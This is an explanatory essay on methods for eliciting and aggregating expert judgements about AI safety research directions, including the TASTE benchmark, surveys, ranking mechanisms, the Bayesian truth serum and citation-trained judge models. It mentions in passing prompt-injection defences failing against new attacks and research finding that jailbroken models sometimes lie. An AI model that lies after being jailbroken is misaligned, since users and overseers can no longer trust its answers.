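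The three questions with the highest importance scores were how to validate forecasts of AI progress (4.62), how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54), and which questions matter for practical decisions in the near term (4.48). Participants could skip items, and only eight people rated the first question. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.74, so the average has a standard error of about 0.26 (0.74 ÷ √8), far larger than the gaps between the top three scores. The lowest feasibility score on the list, 2.13, went to the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be, which scored 4.10 for importance. Among methods, combinations of statistics and judgement scored highest, at 4.52. Delphi scored 3.69, compared with an average of 3.64.

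The facilitators influenced the result more than they would in a plain survey. They shortened the answers, which removed nuances, and listed the topics roughly in order of how much interest participants had shown, so the raters saw that order before scoring. They also accidentally left "What are the most important forecasting targets?" off the scoring sheet, although it was the first question on their list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn against taking a low score to mean that a question is unimportant, since at least one expert had named each one as a priority.

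They also advise people new to elicitation not to practise on AI experts. The pool is small, and experts who tire of bad questionnaires may refuse the next one.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety research, and needed human judgements reliable enough to compare with the models' judgements. They collected these with a procedure similar to IDEA, and checked at each stage whether it was making researchers agree.

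The researchers judged 135 short proposals for empirical safety projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all. To produce the questions, the model started from 93 real proposals for four-month fellowship projects and worked backwards to questions that might have prompted them. In one question, a researcher says that defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) score well on benchmarks, but new kinds of attack still get through in real use, and asks what research would help. The model drafted 80 proposals for each question, and a series of automated filters, with some human review, reduced these to three.

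Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. For each question, four of them first scored the proposals alone. A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person revised their own scores.

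If Ruth and Daniel are one of these pairs, they will probably agree more after arguing, even if only because one of them gets tired. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, who had discussed the same proposals separately. If Ruth's views move closer to those of people who never heard Daniel's arguments, she has probably noticed something in the proposals that they noticed too.

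### When discussion raised agreement

The table shows how often researchers agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals was better. Both proposals answer the same question. The number of preferences is in brackets, and agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
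| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%, both close to chance. Agreement was clear only among judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after talking.

Baig and colleagues summarise this as an improvement in agreement from 53% to 68%, but they compare all judgements before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. The confident judgements already agreed 59% of the time before discussion, so selecting them accounts for 6 of the 15 percentage points. The other 9 points appeared after the discussion.

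The 9-point rise is uncertain. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which for 68% of 65 preferences is √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 65), or 5.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, which is above chance but includes the 59% from before the discussion. The same method gives an interval of roughly −7 to +25 points for the rise, so discussion might have had no effect. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this, because the same people and proposals appear in many of the comparisons. Leaving out ties also reduces the 65 preferences to 58.

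One researcher supplied 30 of those 58 comparisons. This person's agreement with the other pair rose only from 59% across all their first-round judgements to 62% in their confident judgements after discussion. The other six who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed about 75% of the time, but they contributed only 28 comparisons, and one contributed just two.

Other results make it more plausible that discussion helped. Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, adding hundreds of comparisons. Among strong-confidence judgements, agreement rose from 54% before discussion to 64% after, while the rest stayed near 50%. These comparisons reuse the same scores, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. Averaging the two partners' first scores, without any discussion, gave 57%, no better than the 59% for confident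 researchers on their own.

Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. A researcher who learns that she misread a proposal may stop reporting strong confidence in her judgement of it, so the strong judgements then include one fewer bad one. This would explain why agreement rose among strong judgements and fell among the others. A funder who copied the procedure should therefore ask for confidence again after the discussion, because averaging everyone's revised scores regardless of confidence could lose most of the benefit.

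### What the researchers were disagreeing about

Baig and colleagues recorded 129 disagreements in the pairs' conversations and sorted them by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, they disagreed about how far a proposal answered its question. In 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. Closer reading or a pointer to the right paper might have settled all of these, which make up 37% of the total.

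Another 44% were real differences of judgement. In 23% the researchers expected different things to happen, for example about whether a technique would still work in new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The remaining 19% had other causes. (An AI model summarised the conversations, drew up the categories and did the sorting, so these percentages are approximate.)

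In one case, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces inside a model, because it was a simple first step that later work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They still disagreed after coming to understand each other's views. She ended up giving the two proposals equal scores but ranked her original choice slightly ahead, and he kept his own order.

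A funder could respond differently to each kind of disagreement. In an ordinary survey, a low score from a reviewer who misunderstood the proposal looks the same as one from a reviewer who understood it and found a flaw. Such misreadings are easy to prevent, for instance by asking every reviewer to summarise the proposal in a sentence before scoring it. A small experiment can sometimes settle a disagreement about whether a technique works. But if Ruth cares more about foundations and Daniel cares more about novelty, more evidence about the proposal won't resolve their disagreement. The funder has to say which matters more, as with the weights in a CHNRI exercise.

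Baig and colleagues also conclude that future studies should give researchers proposals closer to their own specialty. The ten researchers sometimes rated work in areas they didn't know well, which may partly explain why so many of them expected different results from the same technique.

### Why 77% describes the clear cases

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. To raise agreement to this level, they kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons.

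The filter produced 166 pairs, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of these pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Agreement ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs are randomly removed. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement is 70% on 52 pairs.

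Often no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues then compared one outsider's score for the first proposal with another outsider's score for the second, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. This adds noise, because some people score more generously than others. On the 50 pairs where they could compare the result with one person's view of both proposals, the two agreed 83% of the time.

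All these figures describe a small and unusual part of the data. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. Only 65 came with strong confidence, and 19 of those, about 5% of the total, also had a gap of two points. This selection suits a benchmark, which needs reliable answers. But a funder's hardest choices are usually between the last few proposals on a shortlist, which reviewers tend to score alike. The study's 49% figure for all judgements after discussion is a better guide to research proposals in general.

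The benchmark also depends heavily on a few people. Six of the ten researchers supplied all its answers, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92. Baig and colleagues also collected ratings from four of the researchers for 24 more questions, but excluded those ratings because agreement was much lower and they thought the data were worse. They may be right, since they had generated those proposals differently. But we would also expect low agreement if the method works less well than the main results suggest.

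Baig and colleagues describe the 77% as the accuracy of expert researchers, but nobody has carried out the projects to see which were better. If the researchers' errors were unrelated, 77% agreement would mean that each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.77). If they shared a preference for a certain style of project, they could agree just as often but be right much less often.

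### How AI models compared

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs, giving each model the instructions the researchers had worked from. Scores ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so nearly all are consistent with guessing. If 19 people answered 92 questions like these by tossing coins, we would expect the best to get about 60% and the worst about 40%.

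There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it put more effort into reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions when it could see the questions.

Fable 5 scored only 31% when both proposals answered the same question. The models had also been given the researchers' instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but 42% of their explanations on these pairs relied mainly on that criterion, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 rose to 47%, still no better than chance.

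Many models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed one model's stated probability by 25 points on average, although repeating the question in the same order changed it by 16. Swapping changed Fable 5's probability by only 4 points.

Baig and colleagues then asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models tended to prefer the proposals they considered more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with the models' ratings of importance (0.07 to 0.23) and more strongly with their ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The researchers also tended to choose proposals that the models considered less tractable. The models may just be bad at recognising importance, but the researchers may also reward novelty more than a funder would want. A shared preference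 like this can raise agreement among researchers without making their judgements more accurate.

Some readers thought the comparison with humans was unfair. One pointed out that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after talking to a colleague, which the models could not do. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. He defended the test, arguing that a capable model should be able to use extra reasoning time at least as well as a simulated conversation. So far this seems true of Fable 5 but not of most of the other models.

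Another reader objected that neither side had enough time or information. The researchers spent about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes discussing it, and the models couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that short reviews miss a lot. In December 2025 they entered two model-written proposals in the selection for an Anthropic fellowship programme without telling the reviewers. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. They think the second result is partly due to how little time reviewers have and partly due to models being able to write good proposals.

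A third objection was that AI companies could use such a benchmark to train models in research judgement generally, which would speed up work on more powerful AI as well as on safety. The reply was that nobody knows how well gains on one small benchmark carry over to other research, and that the method for collecting judgements matters more than the 92 pairs.

The first objection is a reason to try putting several models through the same rounds of separate answers, discussion and revision. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* for model-simulated experts who estimate the risks of AI. They drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, who said that few people know enough about both AI and the relevant field, and that elicitation takes a lot of their time. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the models would be estimating the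 dangers of systems much like themselves. For a panel of models judging research proposals, a more immediate problem is that discussion could easily strengthen errors they share. Nearly all the models in TASTE put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question.

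## Candid answers from experts who have a stake

Private ratings protect a researcher from pressure by colleagues, but she still has a stake in the result. Ruth works on monitoring, and if the funder puts $10 million into it, her students will probably have jobs for another two years. She also knows more about monitoring than almost anyone else the funder could ask, so leaving her out would mean losing valuable expertise.

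Ruth may overrate monitoring because it is her own field. She may also give whatever answer sounds respectable, and she may be wrong about what her colleagues respect.

### Favouring one's own field

Surveys that send each question to the relevant specialists are especially vulnerable to respondents favouring their own areas. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because their survey was anonymous, and they suggest that future surveys record each respondent's expertise.

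Even with that record, a funder would find the results hard to interpret. Suppose people who work on monitoring rate its importance at 4.8, and other safety researchers rate it at 4.0. The insiders may be protecting their funding, or they may have seen results that outsiders haven't. They may also have moved into monitoring because they already thought it was important. The funder could ask people who used to work on monitoring, though they may be biased against it.

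### What NLP researchers thought their colleagues believed

A researcher who wants to give a respectable answer has to guess what her colleagues think. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested how well researchers do this in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In May and June 2022 they asked researchers whether they agreed with about 30 controversial statements, and what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree. Researchers answered the second question by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

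480 people completed the survey. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of the people who met that condition. These are some of the largest gaps:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
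| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most published NLP research has dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

A student who wanted to combine NLP with linguistics might have dropped the idea because she expected half her reviewers to be unsympathetic, even though four-fifths of respondents wanted more such work. If she then gave a safe answer in a survey about promising directions, the next student would have more reason to underestimate support for the idea.

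The gaps probably overstate how wrong people were. Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, so someone who had no idea and picked the middle range counted as predicting 50%. Predictions about scaling varied widely, and the 47% average may partly reflect this kind of uncertainty. This explanation fits the result for neighbouring sciences less well, since only 11% of respondents chose the correct range. People who said they were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

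The sample was also lopsided. Of the respondents, 73% were academics and 58% were in the United States, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard about the survey. Opinions differed between sectors, sometimes in line with self-interest. Among academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. But 68% of people in industry wanted more work with neighbouring sciences, still well above the average prediction, so the surplus of academics doesn't fully explain the gap between prediction and opinion.

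These answers are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey closed. Most respondents to the AAAI panel's 2025 survey were also sceptical about scaling, but they were a different group answering a different question, so the two results don't show a trend. Finding out whether researchers now understand each other better would require asking for predictions again.

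### How authors judge their own papers

Papers are useful for studying self-assessment because authors, co-authors and reviewers all judge the same work. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had just submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the past four years, and asked how likely it was to accept theirs. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Predictions up to about 35% were fairly accurate. Above that, authors who gave higher predictions were no more likely to have their papers accepted.

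More experienced authors predicted acceptance only slightly better. Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors senior enough to be invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33, and those invited only to review averaged 0.36. Someone who gave every paper a 25.8% chance of acceptance would have scored about 0.19.

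Some of this optimism may have been tactical. The organisers promised to keep the answers from reviewers and co-authors, but an author who feared a leak had a reason to sound confident. The organisers received only about 27% of the possible answers, and the people who didn't reply may have been more realistic.

Authors were better at ranking their own papers. Those who submitted several papers also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time. In about 7% of comparisons, authors expected the conference to prefer what they considered the weaker paper. Asking only what will do well would miss these authors' real opinions, so it helps to ask separately what they think is good.

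Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed 32% of the time, though they knew the work equally well and both had a stake in it. If there is a correct order and their errors are independent, each was right about 80% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues raise the possibility that papers have no objective order.

### Asking authors to rank their papers

An author who scores her own papers can give them all top marks. If she has to rank them, she can only move one up by moving another down. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, uses this in a procedure called the isotonic mechanism. The author ranks her papers, and the conference then finds the scores that fit her ranking while staying as close as possible to the reviewers' scores:

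minimise (r₁ − y₁)² + (r₂ − y₂)² + … + (rₙ − yₙ)²

subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

Paper 1 is the one she ranks first, the y's are the reviewers' average scores, and the r's are the adjusted scores.

Suppose Ruth submits papers A, B and C and ranks them in that order from best to worst, and the reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3. The reviewers disagree with her about the order of A and B, so both get the average of their two scores, which is 6. C keeps its 3. The squared changes add up to 2, and they would add up to more for any other scores that fit her ranking.

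The adjusted scores always have the same sum as the reviewers' scores, so Ruth can't use her ranking to raise all her papers' scores at once. A false ranking also tends to bring her scores closer together. Suppose the reviewers give A, B and C scores of 7, 5 and 3. An honest ranking leaves these unchanged, but if Ruth ranks the papers in reverse, all three get 5.

Whether she minds depends on how she values the scores. Su assumes that an author's benefits from each paper add up, and that each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before (the benefit is a convex function of the score). This is plausible if a talk or an award is worth much more than ordinary acceptance. If the benefit is the square of the score, the honest ranking gives Ruth a total benefit of 49 + 25 + 9 = 83, compared with 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 for the reversed one.

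Su proves that such an author maximizes her expected benefit by ranking honestly if she knows the true order and the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for all her papers. The result also covers an author who is unsure of the order and reports the most accurate ranking she can. It holds on average, but not for every set of reviews. When the reviewers gave 5, 7 and 3, Ruth would have done slightly better by ranking B first, but she had to rank before she knew the scores.

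The proof fails if she only cares how many papers get in. Suppose the conference accepts any paper that scores at least 5. If her three papers have review scores of 7, 5 and 3, an honest ranking gets two of them accepted, and the reversed ranking gets all three accepted.

Su describes other ways to cheat. An author could submit a weak extra paper and rank it last, so that if the reviewers happen to like it, the mechanism raises the scores of her other papers. She could also rank a good joint paper last to help the papers she wrote without that co-author.

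### The trials at ICML

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested the mechanism at the International Conference on Machine Learning, another leading conference. They collected rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors and told the authors that the rankings wouldn't affect decisions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07 (19% to 23%), depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

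The adjusted scores were closer to what other reviewers thought, which may differ from what the papers were worth. Some of the improvement would occur even with random rankings. Suppose two papers both deserve a 5, and reviewers give one a 4 and the other a 6. If a coin toss ranks the paper with the 4 higher, the mechanism changes both scores to 5 and removes the error; otherwise it changes nothing. The mechanism should therefore have to do better with the actual rankings than with random ones, as well as beat the raw scores.

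The authors' rankings did contain some information. Papers that authors ranked first averaged 4.80 from reviewers, and those they ranked last averaged 4.50. Su and colleagues also looked at the 81 papers that the conference chose for talks. The 81 highest adjusted scores included 32 of them, which fell to 26 when the experimenters reversed a fifth of the rankings. But the 81 highest raw scores included 31, so the mechanism hardly improved the selection of the best papers. (The test favours raw scores, because the people who chose the talks had seen them.)

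Authors had little reason to cheat in 2023 because nothing depended on the rankings, and 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Co-authors disagreed in 26% to 31% of comparisons, about as often as at NeurIPS, which weakens the assumption that each author knows the true order. A follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), compares the rankings with each paper's later citation count and presents authors' rankings as a strong predictor of citations.

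ICML 2026 was the first conference to use the adjusted scores in its decisions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rejoinder* that the conference includes a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length, with results due later in the year. Length matters because authors with many papers benefit most from the adjustment, and an author with only one paper has nothing to rank. Su and colleagues mainly want to use the scores to flag papers that need a closer look, which gives authors less reason to game them than automatic acceptance would.

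A funder could use the mechanism within one lab. If Ruth proposes three monitoring projects, her ranking of them could make the reviewers' scores more accurate, and she couldn't use it to raise the projects' total score. But she also couldn't use it to tell the funder that reviewers had underrated all three, or how monitoring compares with Daniel's work on latent knowledge.

The funder could instead ask Ruth to rank every direction in the field. She would gain only from a high score for monitoring, so her best strategy would be to rank it first whatever she believed. Funding is also usually a yes-or-no decision, and the proof fails for such decisions even for papers. The published trials all used finished papers, and nobody appears to have tried the mechanism on whole research directions.

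### Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted

Dražen Prelec's method can compare Ruth's direction with Daniel's, because it doesn't need each respondent to own several items. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Each person then gets a score made of two parts:

answer score = log(actual share who gave your answer ÷ average predicted share for it)

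prediction score = the sum over all answers of actual share × log(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average in the first part is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and converting back. The second part is at most zero, which it reaches if your prediction is exactly right. The organisers can choose how much weight to give the second part.

Suppose the funder asks ten researchers which of the two directions should get the $10 million. Four choose latent knowledge, and each predicts that 30% of the group will do so. The other six choose monitoring, and each predicts that 20% of the group will choose latent knowledge.

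| | Latent knowledge | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Average predicted share | 23.5% | 75.8% |
| Answer score | 0.53 | −0.23 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total, with equal weights | 0.51 | −0.34 |

Latent knowledge scores higher although most people chose monitoring, because more people chose it than the group predicted.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Daniel favours research on latent knowledge, so he expects more support for it than Ruth does. He therefore expects people like her to underestimate that support, so an honest answer seems like his best option even if he thinks he is in the minority. In theory, this works if there are many respondents who start from the same background beliefs, people who share an opinion draw the same conclusions from it, and everyone else answers honestly.

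The Bayesian truth serum has worked in at least one simple setting. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise these, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully.

Researchers also use the same data to guess which answer is correct. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that it's Harrisburg say no, but expect others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicts, which suggests that it's the right answer. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that, unlike a prediction market, this method doesn't require the organisers to find out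 the truth later. That would suit research directions, where the truth may take decades to emerge. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

The NLP survey shows why a funder should be careful with this rule. If we use its published averages as a rough substitute for geometric means, agreeing with the statement on scaling scores log(0.17 ÷ 0.47) = −1.02 and disagreeing scores log(0.83 ÷ 0.53) = 0.45, so the rule favours the sceptics. They may be right, since the statement was very strong, but they would have scored well even if they were wrong, as long as enthusiasts on social media had led everyone to overestimate support for scaling. People with the surprising answer in the Pennsylvania case know something that the others don't, whereas in a dispute about research they may just be quieter.

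The theory behind the payments also assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs, which specialists in different fields don't. A group that underestimates the support for its favourite direction would raise that direction's score. Small samples are a problem too. Some areas in surveys of AI safety research have only three respondents, so one person's answer changes the actual share by 33 percentage points. Ruth would also gain far more from a $10 million programme in her field than from any survey payment, so if her answer could affect the grant, she might reasonably ignore the score.

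Neither remedy corrects sincere bias. If Daniel has persuaded himself over ten years that latent knowledge is the most important problem in the field, he is being honest when he says so and has no reason to change his answer under either remedy.

Nobody appears to have used Prelec's formula to pay researchers for their opinions on which directions to fund. The NLP survey came closest, since it collected both answers and predictions, but its organisers gave $10 to charity for each respondent, whatever that person answered.

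## Inferring the judgement from choices instead of explanations

Ruth can answer every question honestly without knowing why she prefers one proposal to another. The funder could collect a few hundred of her choices and look for a formula that reproduces them, instead of asking for her reasons. Psychologists have studied experts this way for more than half a century, and AI researchers now do something similar with language models.

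### Fitting a formula to an expert's ratings

Psychologists call the older method policy capturing. The funder lists some features of each proposal, Ruth rates about a hundred proposals, and a regression finds the weights that bring a simple formula as close as possible to her ratings. Suppose the result is:

rating = 2 + 3 × (tests on real agents) + 1 × (team has built a monitor before) − 0.5 × (cost in millions of dollars)

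An inexperienced team that wants $2 million to test on real agents would get 2 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 4. The formula gives testing on real agents three times as much weight as the team's experience, which Ruth may not have realized.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that such formulas were, on average, slightly more accurate than the experts they copied. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas had an average correlation of 0.31.

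Robyn Dawes found the same thing in graduate admissions, a case closer to research. An admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students. The correlation was 0.25 for a formula fitted to the committee's ratings.

A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. Ruth may mark a proposal down because she read it late in the day or just after a brilliant one. The formula keeps what is regular in her ratings and drops the rest. If R is the correlation between the formula and her ratings, m the correlation between the formula and later success, and u the correlation between later success and whatever the formula leaves out of her ratings, then

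Ruth's accuracy = R × m + √(1 − R²) × u

Suppose R is 0.8 and m is 0.5. If everything the formula leaves out of Ruth's judgement is noise, u is zero and her accuracy is 0.4, worse than the formula's 0.5. She does better than the formula only if u is above about 0.17. This could happen if she knows something that isn't on the list of features, such as that another lab has already tried the idea and failed. So the comparison shows whether the part of her judgement that the formula misses makes her more or less accurate than the formula.

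Dawes also found that the exact weights hardly matter. In the admissions case, formulas with random weights of the right sign (0.39) did better than the copy of the committee, and a formula with equal weights did better still (0.48). The experts' main contribution may therefore be knowing which features to look at and whether each counts for or against, which a funder could learn from Ruth in an afternoon's interview.

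Goldberg and Dawes could compare the formulas with experts because they had diagnoses and later grades or ratings to check against. A funder choosing research directions usually has no such data. The method also depends on which features someone chooses to list. If nobody records whether a proposal uses a toy dataset, the formula can't give that any weight, however much Ruth cares about it.

### Turning comparisons into scores

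Many researchers find it easier to say which of two proposals is better than to give each a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each option a strength s, and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the funder collects 15 choices for each pair of three directions.

| Pair | Choices | Chance under the fitted model |
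|---|---|---|
| Monitoring against latent knowledge | 10 to 5 | 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Latent knowledge against provable safety | 10 to 5 | 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67% |
| Monitoring against provable safety | 12 to 3 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% |

Strengths of 4 for monitoring, 2 for latent knowledge and 1 for provable safety fit these choices exactly. A computer finds them by adjusting the strengths until each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For example, monitoring won 22 of its 30 comparisons, and its expected number of wins is 15 × 67% + 15 × 80% = 22.

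The model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. From the first two rows alone, it would estimate the same three strengths and so predict an 80% chance for the third row. With a hundred directions, this means experts don't have to compare all 4,950 pairs.

Only the ratios between strengths mean anything, so the funder can't learn from the scores whether all three directions are poor. A ratio of 4 to 1 also doesn't mean that monitoring would do four times as much good. If every researcher slightly preferred monitoring, it would win every comparison and its strength would have no upper limit.

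The model also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale. Suppose researchers prefer monitoring to latent knowledge 10 to 5, latent knowledge to provable safety 10 to 5, and provable safety to monitoring 10 to 5. Each direction wins 15 of its 30 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, even though researchers favoured one direction two to one in each. They may have judged one pair by importance and another by tractability.

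### Learning from citations

With a language model, nobody has to list the features. The model is given the text of two options, and training adjusts it until it tends to choose the same option people chose. This takes a great many choices, so researchers have mostly used existing records.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to train a model to judge papers. Its dataset has 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same field and about the same time, but one has significantly more citations. The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning, and names the paper it predicts has more citations. Training rewards it when it is right.

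Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 other pairs, showing each pair in both orders and counting an answer as correct only if the model named the right paper both times. Their best model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any of this training. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the two models are roughly tied. In computer science, the field that includes AI, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87.5% and the trained model 83.5%. An AI funder would therefore gain little from the special training, except a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

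The smallest model's gain looks the largest, from 5.3% to 61.9%. Guessing at random for each order of the two papers would score 25%, so 5.3% suggests that the untrained model usually picked whichever paper was in a certain position. Much of what it learned may have been to stop favouring that position.

The best model also predicted which of two conference submissions had better review scores (88.5%) and which of two papers got more attention online (86.3%). Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of broad scientific judgement. But work on a fashionable topic may well attract citations, good reviews and social media posts, so a model that recognised such topics would do well on all three tests.

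They tried to rule out some simple explanations. The model never sees authors' names, but it might recognise a famous group from its topics, so they tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same university researcher, and on 245 pairs matched by topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Fame and broad topic can't account for the whole improvement, though fashion within a topic still might.

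Models had done much worse on a harder benchmark from late 2025. It ranked 38 papers, all on reinforcement learning methods for language models, by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Leading models of the time saw only a summary of each paper's core idea, and all of them predicted the ranking poorly. The papers were much more alike than most pairs of papers in a general collection, and every one had at least 20 citations. A funder's shortlist is probably more like this set than like pairs chosen for large differences in citations.

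Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive in the future. By that definition, a negative result that keeps ten groups from wasting a year, or a safety measure that companies adopt without writing about it, may have almost no impact. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years of neglect. Their model also uses abstracts written after the work was finished, which often report the results, while a funder has to choose before there are any.

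They then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. That model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases, but nobody has carried out the ideas.

### Learning from journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations take years to build up, depend on the author's network and the journal's prestige, and aren't what reviewers see when they decide. They instead trained their models on which journals had published which work.

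Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers. Gong and colleagues then reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict its journal's tier. In management, where they also tested people, they trained the models on 4,479 pitches and tested them on 120 others, for which random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

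| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading language models, on average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| A model trained to reason in words first | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of the 48 editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on the tiers | 59.2% |

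In the other seven fields, the best model's score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The comparison with the editors is less impressive than it looks. Each pitch had about three expert votes, and the 41.6% covers only the 89 pitches without a tied vote. The pitches also left out methods and results, which editors normally rely on. The model had seen thousands of examples of where the boundaries between tiers lie, while the editors had to use their own idea of a top paper. The editors hardly agreed about tiers (0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed moderately about how the pitches ranked (0.31).

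Another test by Gong and colleagues shows how much the tier boundaries matter. They showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better, so the models didn't need to know where a tier begins. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after, so it already had most of the ability to rank pitches. Several leading models that looked close to guessing on the four tiers scored between 74% and 79% on pairs. Comparing the trained model with the editors on pairs would be much more informative than the comparison of 59% against 42%.

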